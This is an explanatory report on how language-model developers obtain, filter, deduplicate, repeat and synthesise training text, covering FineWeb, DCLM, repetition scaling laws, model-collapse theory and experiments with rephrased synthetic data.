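California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to the public there to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description must include details such as the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, whether the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. Neither law requires developers to report how a dataset affected the finished model. The Allen Institute's documentation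 of Olmo 3, which no law required, is far more useful for this because it reports test scores before and after each stage of training.

System cards, the documents that companies release with new models, are briefer still. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, from May 2025, lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data generated inside the company. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a similar list. The cards show that both companies get data in several ways at once, but they don't give amounts.

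User data has probably grown in importance since then. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. The change didn't apply to business customers. OpenAI also trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Coding sessions can help with the coverage gap described earlier, because they record the request, the failed attempts and the corrections behind a finished program. They also give companies with many users a source of data that others can't buy, but only those companies know how much it has helped.

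### Training on a competitor's outputs

A smaller company can save much of the cost of developing a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *Transformer's A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts the benefit at several times the company's own computing power, and reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, did this illicitly. Distillation is common, and the Olmo team did it openly with other developers' models, so the dispute is over whether the three companies had permission.

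The allegation comes from a competitor, Anthropic, and the best evidence for it would be account logs that outsiders can't inspect. Even with the logs, outsiders could confirm only that someone collected a great many answers, not how much of a Chinese model's ability came from those answers rather than from its developer's own data and methods. If Anthropic is right, blocking such collection would slow companies that trail the frontier more than those at the front, which have no stronger model to copy.

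## Experiments on filtering, cleaning and repeating data

Anthropic's engineers compared models trained on different selections of books, but the results never became public. Open developers and university groups publish similar comparisons. They train several copies of a small model on different data, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in test scores to the data. On some tests, good cleaning lets a small model reach the same score with a fraction of the training. The experiments also suggest that the best amount of cleaning depends on how much compute a developer has, and that text keeps most of its value for the first few repetitions.

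### One page through the pipeline

FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, has one of the best-documented pipelines. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and the experiments behind it. The page on bicycle repair from the first section can serve as an example.

A web page arrives as HTML, with the main text mixed in with menus, adverts and cookie notices, and a program extracts that text. Common Crawl offers a text version of every page, but it keeps much of the clutter. Penedo and colleagues chose another extractor by looking at its output, then confirmed by training that it gave a better model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a testbed for comparing datasets, that better extraction raised a score built from 22 tests by at least 2.5 points.

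Like the Olmo team, FineWeb's developers removed adult sites and non-English pages. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and FineWeb drops pages that score below 0.65, regardless of their quality.

The page must then pass rules about the shape of its text. Many of these rules come from older datasets, and the FineWeb team added three of its own. To find them, the team compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl, looked for statistics that differed between the two, and tested 16 candidate rules by training models. One of the three discards any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The bicycle page would fail if it were mostly a list of parts, even an accurate and useful one. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

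After removing near-copies, developers can use a trained classifier to filter pages by content. For a stricter version called FineWeb-Edu, the team had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school level so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and used it to rate all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Keeping the pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. The standard of quality therefore depended on one model's scores and the instructions a few researchers wrote for it.

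Li and colleagues instead used a classifier that favours pages resembling answers in a dataset of instructions or good posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A guide to oiling a chain might score well by this standard and badly by FineWeb-Edu's. They also found that people's ratings of quality had only limited value for picking out good training data. This may be because a reader can tell whether a page is well written, but not what a model would learn from it.

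Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, measure that more directly. They take a nearly finished model with a billion parameters, train it on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate data, and see whether its scores rise. This takes about 110 chip-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Data that raises the scores is then used to train the classifier, as examples of good text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes saving effort by grouping similar pages, estimating each group's quality, and keeping or dropping whole groups.

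A developer may also remove pages that contain questions from the tests it plans to use, because a model could otherwise score well from memory. This filter depends on the choice of tests, not the quality of the page, so it can remove excellent pages. Li and colleagues released tools for finding such pages but left them in their pool of raw text, noting that their effect on scores remains largely unclear.

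Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use, usually by training small models on different mixtures. When Li and colleagues compared four older datasets, RefinedWeb performed better than two that added sources such as Wikipedia. This fits the finding that filtered web text alone can be enough, which is behind Epoch's revised estimate.

### Finding near-copies

Suppose a bicycle shop copies the repair page and adds a paragraph about its opening hours. A program that looks for exact copies would miss the duplicate. Comparing every pair of pages would catch it, but with billions of pages there are too many pairs to compare.

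FineWeb estimates how similar two pages are with a shortcut called MinHash. It cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words, turns each sequence into a number using a fixed rule called a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity *s*, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one page has 400 sequences and another has the same 400 plus 100 new ones, *s* is 400/500, or 0.8.

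The program does this with 112 hash functions, which it sorts into 14 bands of eight. Two pages count as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. All eight agree in a given band with probability *s*⁸, so the chance of a match somewhere is

*P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴*

For the shop's page, *s*⁸ is about 0.17 and *P* is 92%. At a similarity of 0.75, *P* is 77%, and at 0.5 it is only 5%. The program then joins matches into clusters and keeps one randomly chosen page from each. People chose the settings, which target pages that are at least 75% similar. More hash functions would give a sharper cut-off but use more compute.

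The FineWeb team found that removing more copies does not always help, contrary to what it had expected. It first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the text with all its copies. To find out why, the team took a 2013 crawl that had lost about 90% of its text and trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more adverts and lists of keywords, perhaps because pages that stay online for years, and so appear in many crawls, tend to be worth reading.

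The team then removed copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and clearly improved the model. FineWeb therefore still contains repeated pages from different crawls, and its final 15 trillion tokens are not all distinct.

### What cleaning adds

DCLM contains the most systematic comparisons. Li and colleagues fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, so that only the data varied. They ran 416 baseline experiments and scored the models on up to 53 tests. At the largest scale, changing only the details of the quality classifier produced scores from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects where guessing gives 25%. The best classifier was one of the simplest and looked only at words and pairs of words.

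The team used the resulting dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of classifiers, because the two models differed in more than their data.

FineWeb-Edu gave similar gains. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either the filtered or the unfiltered data. The educational filter raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

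Both datasets date from 2024, and developers have since improved on them. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained three 1.2-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens from a different English dataset. The average score on nine tests was 42.3 for FineWeb, 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 for their own Ultra-FineWeb. Keeping only pages that several classifiers agreed on raised the average to 46.3. Using the classifier's own selections to improve it for another round brought no further gain.

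The gains in average score were uneven across the nine tests. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised scores on each of the two ARC tests by about ten points but lowered five of the nine scores, one of them by 2.8 points. Ultra-FineWeb avoided most of those losses, but the ARC tests still accounted for two thirds of its total gain over FineWeb. Filters that select pages resembling school lessons improve scores on questions like those in school exams.

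Filters also change what the data covers. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A filter that raises a model's average benchmark score might therefore remove text that would help the model with contracts.

### What a repeated token is worth

A developer that has used all its good text can train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on about 178 billion tokens, one without repeating any text and the other with four passes over the same 44 billion tokens. The model trained on repeated text had a prediction error only 0.5%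 higher.

The group summarised its runs in a formula:

*D′ = U + 15.4U(1 − e^(−R/15.4))*

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of extra passes after the first, and *D′* the number of fresh tokens that would have taught the model as much. In the formula, each pass is worth about 94% of the one before. The constant, 15.39 before rounding, comes from fitting the formula to the runs.

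| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Average value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | – |

By this formula, three passes over the same data are worth about 2.9 passes over fresh data, so Epoch AI's allowance for repetition looks reasonable. But if training runs keep growing 2.2-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, going from one pass to four would cover less than two years of growth.

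The formula describes typical runs better than extreme ones. It accounts for 78% of the variation among the 182 runs it is based on, compared with 14% if repeated text is assumed to be as good as new. But Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which extra passes made the model worse. The formula therefore predicts that performance will level off where a real model may get worse, as some of theirs did after 44 passes. They also cite an earlier experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly damaged a model.

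Code can replace some of the missing text. In the same project, replacing up to half of the text with Python code didn't lower scores on language tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested doubling a dataset by adding code, then training on it four times, which they expected to work as well as having eight times as much text.

Shortages usually affect one part of a dataset rather than the whole. A developer may have plenty of English web pages but little Welsh or tax law. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the formula to this case, in which one part of the mixture is unlimited and the developer has to repeat the scarce parts many times during training.

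### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that better training settings could stop extra passes from doing harm, and later work supports them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) considered a developer with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With the usual settings, more passes or more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it was memorising its training text. Larger models kept improving when the researchers raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual setting.

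The group also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. By extrapolation, an ensemble of infinitely many models of infinite size, combined with the stronger penalty, would match what the usual method would have achieved with 5.17 times as much data. An actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much data, and a single model of that size matched it with 2.09 times as much.

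In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison gives the ensemble an advantage, because the single model kept its original settings. Changing just one of them, the batch size, had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Running eight models also takes eight times as much compute as running one, although distilling an ensemble into a single small model can keep most of the benefit.

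Later methods have added smaller gains. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines strong weight decay with hiding random parts of the text during training. By the paper's formula, this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data. The idea of hiding text comes from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that these models outperform ordinary ones when text is scarce and developers must repeat it.

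These savings require a great deal of compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in Kim's experiment had seven parameters for every distinct token and made eight passes. In the same proportions, a run on 100 trillion distinct tokens would need a model with 700 trillion parameters and about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, roughly 7,000 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A developer could use a milder version of the method, with less compute and smaller data savings. The methods look more useful for small specialist collections, where even heavy repetition takes relatively little compute. The maths result suggests this too, although 4 billion tokens is still far more than exists on many subjects.

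### When strict filters backfire

The diminishing value of repeated text helps explain why a filter that improves a small model can hold back a large one. Suppose a strict filter leaves a developer with 2 trillion tokens of excellent text, and a looser one leaves 20 trillion of mixed quality. The strict filter is the obvious choice for a training run of 2 trillion tokens. A run of 80 trillion tokens would need 40 passes over the strict set, equivalent to about 30 trillion new tokens by Muennighoff's formula, or four passes over the looser set, equivalent to about 75 trillion. The strict set would be better only if the model learned about two and a half times as much from each of its tokens.

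Scarcity may not be the only reason to loosen filters as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10% or 30% of a web dataset, or on all of it. The strictest filter worked best with little compute, but looser ones overtook it as compute grew, even though no model saw the same text twice. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. When model size stayed fixed and only training length increased, the shift towards looser filters was much more gradual.

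Wang and colleagues report a similar reversal. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better than those trained on FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but worse after 380 billion. Repetition can't explain this, because FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens. More likely, the filter removed too many pages about ordinary life.

Not every experiment shows this pattern. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the strictness of a quality classifier across several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs. It attributes the conflicting result partly to extrapolation.

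Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether developers will eventually need filters at all. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes until each stopped improving or the compute ran out. The strictest filter, a copy of DCLM's pipeline, kept 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw text was worse than four of the five filtered versions and looked likely to remain so. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text beat all five after enough training.

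Adding junk did surprisingly little harm. Mohri and colleagues mixed in random strings of letters, or extra web pages with their words in random order. The smallest model did worse, but larger ones nearly caught up with models trained without the junk. Some even learned from the scrambled pages, where related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to treat junk as a separate kind of text. They don't expect this to work for convincing falsehoods, and a model that read often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen would probably learn it. In a small check on four subjects, GPT-5 mini found at least ten times as many web pages supporting the right answer to a test question as contradicting it.

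Developers still have reason to filter now, because the amount of training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the collection. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass when the collection had 670 million tokens but ten when it had 10 billion. For the 240 trillion tokens of raw web text in DCLM's pool, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake text selected by RefinedWeb's moderate filters at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the largest known training run and ten times the 2030 forecast they cite.

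If the prediction held, developers could eventually use text they now discard. Using all web text, instead of the 10% to 40% that Epoch counts as usable, would multiply the supply by 2.5 to 10. At the growth rate used above, the extra text would last about one to three more years.

### From small models to the frontier

The experiments are far smaller than the training runs they are meant to guide. DCLM's largest experiment took about 10²³ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. FineWeb's longest comparisons took less than a hundred-thousandth of that estimate. Researchers have to assume that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one.

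Within a limited range of model sizes, the ways of preparing data that work best for small models usually work best for larger ones too. In DCLM, Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that scores for models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation between 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models was 0.98. But text is artificially plentiful in DCLM, because each model's training data is selected from a pool about 57 times as large as the amount it trains on. Even a filter that discards 98% of the pool leaves enough text to train the model without repeating any. A developer choosing 80 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion has only three times what it needs, and DCLM's rankings could easily change when text is that limited.

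Experiments on small samples can also hide the effect of duplicates. Penedo and colleagues simulated a dataset of 20 trillion tokens in which every page appeared 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every page was unique. In a sample of a trillion tokens, most pages appeared several times, up to about eight.

Forecasts for larger models deserve particular caution. Wang and colleagues trained 36 models, none with more than 800 million parameters, and used the models' prediction errors to estimate the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens. They predicted that using Ultra-FineWeb in place of the usual high-quality data would raise the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 26% to 59%. They didn't train the larger model to check, and the predicted gain is far larger than any they measured directly.

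The tests are another weak point. Models this small can't write a working program of any length or finish a long task, so researchers rely on short multiple-choice questions. Models trained on Wang's three datasets scored between 29% and 32% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The FineWeb and Mohri experiments also stopped after pre-training. A dataset that gives slightly worse results at that point might still lead to better results after reinforcement learning, for example because it contains more examples of people working through problems. Leading developers may have tested this at full scale without publishing the results.

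## Theory and experiments on training with model-written text

A developer that has filtered its human text and trained on it several times can also use a model to write more text. Theorists have warned that models trained on other models' output get worse from one generation to the next, an effect known as model collapse. Yet developers use such text on a large scale, including the K2 Team, which used 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and most experiments find that it helps when mixed with human text. The theory and the experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the best-known theorems describe a way of using synthetic text that developers mostly avoid.

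### Copies of copies

The simplest example of collapse replaces the language model with a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution. Start with *n* measurements, such as people's heights, and estimate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Then throw the measurements away, draw *n* new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean. After *k* rounds,

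*expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ*

With 100 measurements, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

Correcting the estimate so that it is right on average doesn't prevent collapse. Each round still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and losses outweigh gains of the same size, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with high variance keep the average unchanged, while the typical run falls to about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a fixed sample size *n*, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that this takes roughly *n* rounds.

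Since training sets have trillions of tokens, that kind of collapse would take far more generations than anyone will train. Rare items can disappear much sooner. If a word makes up one in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns only from that sample gives the word no probability, so it never comes back. Words that are more common in the original text survive longer. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items early collapse, and the later convergence on a narrow range of outputs late collapse.

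They also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained each later generation on the previous one's continuations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

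The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it tends to leave out unusual text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports a version of the bell-curve loop in which a similar bias in sampling made the variance collapse quickly, even with 10,000 samples a round. If a bias toward typical values removes 10% of the variance each round, less than half is left after seven rounds, however large the sample. For a developer with trillions of tokens, such bias is a more realistic danger than small samples.

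### Keeping the original data

The theorem assumes that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep all the data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection as large as the original. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

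Prediction error rose each round when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Accumulated datasets are also larger, so the team tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on those still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

A linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, helps explain the difference. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first model. With accumulation, the new data in round *i* is 1/*i* of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error never rises more than 65% above the first model's. For a purely synthetic dataset that grows each round, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit but reaches only about 5.2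 after 100 rounds.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that increasing the sample size faster can stop the decline even without the original data. In the bell-curve example, if the sample size grows from 100 to 400, 900 and so on, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original. However, the ever larger datasets require more computation.

Most developers probably come closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Archives still hold web pages from before chatbots, and developers can keep using scanned books. Developers also train on text from other companies' models, both deliberately and because it is on the web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this.

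Accumulation doesn't prevent every kind of loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes research that defines collapse as rising error from research that defines it as shrinking variety. A model could lose variety without its error rising. For example, a language model might lose information about obscure subjects while its average score held up. A level error also shows only that the synthetic stories did little harm, since keeping them hardly improved the models.

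### Why some synthetic data can help and too much can't

A stronger-sounding result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, again with a linear model. In the simplest case, when there are many more examples than parameters, the error on real data is approximately

*error = σ²d/n + p²c²*

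Here *n* is the total number of examples, *d* the number of parameters, *σ*² the amount of random noise in the examples, *p* the synthetic share, and *c*² a measure of how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. With more data the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change unless the synthetic share falls. Dohmatob and colleagues call this limit strong model collapse. More data eventually stops helping, whereas in Shumailov's version of collapse each generation is worse than the one before.

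The first version of the paper says that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause this, while *Context Collapse* (2026), a short survey, gives 0.1%. Such a small share matters only with a lot of data. Suppose *d* is 100, *σ*² is 1 and *c*² is 0.01. With 1% synthetic data, the second term is one millionth, and the first term falls to that level only at 100 million examples.

The formula shows why a developer that is short of human data might still want synthetic data. With the same values and 10,000 human examples, the error is about 0.010. Adding 10,000 synthetic examples lowers it to 0.0075, because the larger sample reduces the error from noise by more than the wrong rule increases the error. With a million synthetic examples, the error is about 0.010 again. The theorem is a reason to avoid synthetic data mainly for a developer that could get more human data instead.

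Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small GPT-2 models on children's stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. The researchers expected scores to level off eventually but didn't observe this in the mixtures they tried.

The theorem assumes that the synthetic data has a fixed error that nobody corrects, and that the aim is to match the real data. The second assumption often doesn't hold, because developers don't want a model that writes like the average web page. If clear explanations are closer to what they want than raw web text is, rewriting a page as an explanation can bring the training data closer to the target.

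### Checking what the model wrote

Developers can also correct errors by discarding bad outputs. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are right. The training data is more accurate than the model that wrote it because the checker adds information about which answers are right.

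The same checker works badly on much harder problems. If the model solves only 1% of them, the checker accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. A checker with the same misconceptions as the model would also miss the mistakes that most need correcting.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses the checking of synthetic data in a linear model. Whether retraining on the data the checker accepts improves the model depends on the amount of synthetic data, the checker's bias and how strict it is. Strict checking removes more noise, but it also biases the model more towards the checker's errors. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked synthetic data and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written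 dataset.

Checks this reliable exist mostly for maths and code, so the collapse theorems are least relevant there. A developer can check that a rewritten essay about the French Revolution agrees with the original, but has no simple way to test whether the original was right. For ordinary prose, developers therefore depend more on keeping human text in the training mixture and basing new text on real documents.

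### Where the new text gets its information

There are several ways to make synthetic text, and they differ in where the information comes from.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real page. It might turn the bicycle repair page into an encyclopedia entry, or into a question and answer about which way to turn the pedals. The facts come from the page, but the generator, the model doing the rewriting, makes the text clearer and sometimes adds facts or errors of its own. The method is now used at very large scale. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

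A developer can instead give the generator only a seed, such as the topic "bicycle maintenance", and ask for a textbook chapter or a set of exercises. Nearly all the information then comes from the generator's own training, so the method is a form of distillation and offers least to developers of the most advanced models. The seeds mostly control variety, since a generator without varied seeds is likely to repeat the same examples.

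For a small specialist collection, such as a company's manuals, the generator can write many questions, summaries and explanations about each document. The facts still come from the documents, but the new text can spell out connections that the originals leave implicit. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested this on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. Scores kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, up to 700 million tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 4.4% higher, in relative terms, than a system that looked up relevant passages as it answered. Questions and answers from a different subject also helped when mixed with synthetic documents about the target texts, so some of the gain came from practice at recalling facts rather than from the facts themselves. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025)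 instead turns web-scale pre-training documents into material for mathematical reasoning.

Any of these methods can end with a check, and the checker then adds information too. For the same reason, models can invent tasks for their own RL, as long as a grader can tell good attempts from bad ones.

It is hard to keep a generator faithful to its source. *RePro* (2025) trained a small model to rephrase pages accurately and found that its text was better for training than text from models that were only given instructions, including one as strong as GPT-4o. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data* (2026) also trains its generators and rewards them for text that is useful to the model at its current stage of training. It argues that generators that write freely may lose rare material, as in early collapse.

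### Rewriting a small corpus instead of repeating it

A developer with a small amount of excellent text can train on it repeatedly or have a model rewrite it. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, compares the two approaches. The team continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia-style text, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

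| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Rewriting raised the score by about five percentage points. A single rewrite, repeated ten times in training, produced more than two thirds of that gain. Clearer form seems to have mattered more than variety, unless the rewriting model also added useful facts. The team did check that the rewritten passages kept the meaning of the originals. It later applied the method to other large collections, rewriting each at most twice. The report lists factual errors and the difficulty of covering varied subjects among the remaining problems.

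The most careful comparison is a follow-up to the ensemble experiments in the previous section. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web pages containing 200 million tokens, choosing the number of passes and the weight decay that worked best. This tuning makes repetition a much stronger baseline than it is with ordinary settings. They then had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each page, and mixed these with the original text.

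Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.55 to 3.41 on ordinary web text. The team estimates that repetition alone would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to reach the same loss. The gain had almost levelled off by 32 versions. At an average of 708 tokens per rewrite, the generator had written about 3.7 billion tokens, but the improvement was only equivalent to adding about 96 million human tokens.

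Putting all the rewrites of a page in one long document, followed by the original, raised the saving from 1.48 to 1.64 times with the same material. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model learns more from predicting the detailed original after reading less detailed versions. Another method splits a page into pieces and inserts a model-written explanation of how each piece leads to the next. This gave a saving of 1.80 times and raised the average score on three tests by 9%, compared with 5% for simple rewriting.

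These gains may partly come from distillation. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so it could have passed on knowledge that the pages didn't contain. Kim and colleagues think this explains only part of the effect, because more capable models gained more from the synthetic text and other groups have reported gains when models rewrite text for themselves. Kim and colleagues didn't train a generator on only the same human text, because one trained on so little would be too weak to follow instructions. They are more concerned about distillation in the inserted explanations than in the simple rewrites, since writing an explanation gives the generator more opportunity to add its own knowledge.

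Other results suggest that the value of synthetic text depends on more than the generator's knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, found that simply summarising web pages could match Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a much larger model had written from seed material. It also found that having a model continue existing pages was barely better than repeating them. Text written to fill gaps in the web data gave much larger gains, so it isn't enough for synthetic text to be new.

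Some alternatives to rewriting take less compute. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated maths text can largely replace new maths text, but that heavily repeated Wikipedia-style text can't replace new text of that kind. That would make rewriting most useful for factual prose, the kind of text in Moonshot's test. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead alters the original text each time the model trains on it, which doesn't require another model to rewrite it.

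On present evidence, rewriting a small, good corpus works better than repeating it, but not by a large factor. If savings of 1.48 to 1.80 times also held for frontier models, they would delay the point at which text runs out by six to nine months, at the 2.2-fold annual growth used earlier. Writing the text would take less compute than training on it. By the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, having an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite 100 trillion tokens 32 times would take less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute for Grok 4. Training a 2-trillion-parameter model once on the result would take more than 40 times that estimate. A developer would probably reserve such extensive rewriting for its best or scarcest text.

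### Mixtures and purely synthetic training

The largest systematic study of mixing web and synthetic text in pre-training is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or both. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters from outlines and keywords taken from the web.

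Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster in long training runs. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

The speed-up looks larger than the improvement in the model because error falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in tokens. The baseline is also unfiltered Common Crawl text, which serious developers don't use. Ordinary filtering might therefore have achieved some of the gain from rephrasing at lower cost.

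In a finer search, Kang and colleagues concluded that the best share of rephrased text settles at around 30%. This figure is rough, because they list no ratios between 20% and 50% for that search. For model-written textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. Projections to larger models, with the amount of data fixed, were less favourable to synthetic text than projections to longer training.

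A stronger generator didn't necessarily write better training text. Rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better, and its polished prose did worse. DatologyAI likewise found only a marginal gain from increasing the size of the rephrasing model from 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers at the frontier may therefore not need a generator stronger than the model they are training. However, both groups tested rephrasing, where the source page supplies most of the information, whereas a model writing a textbook has to know the subject.

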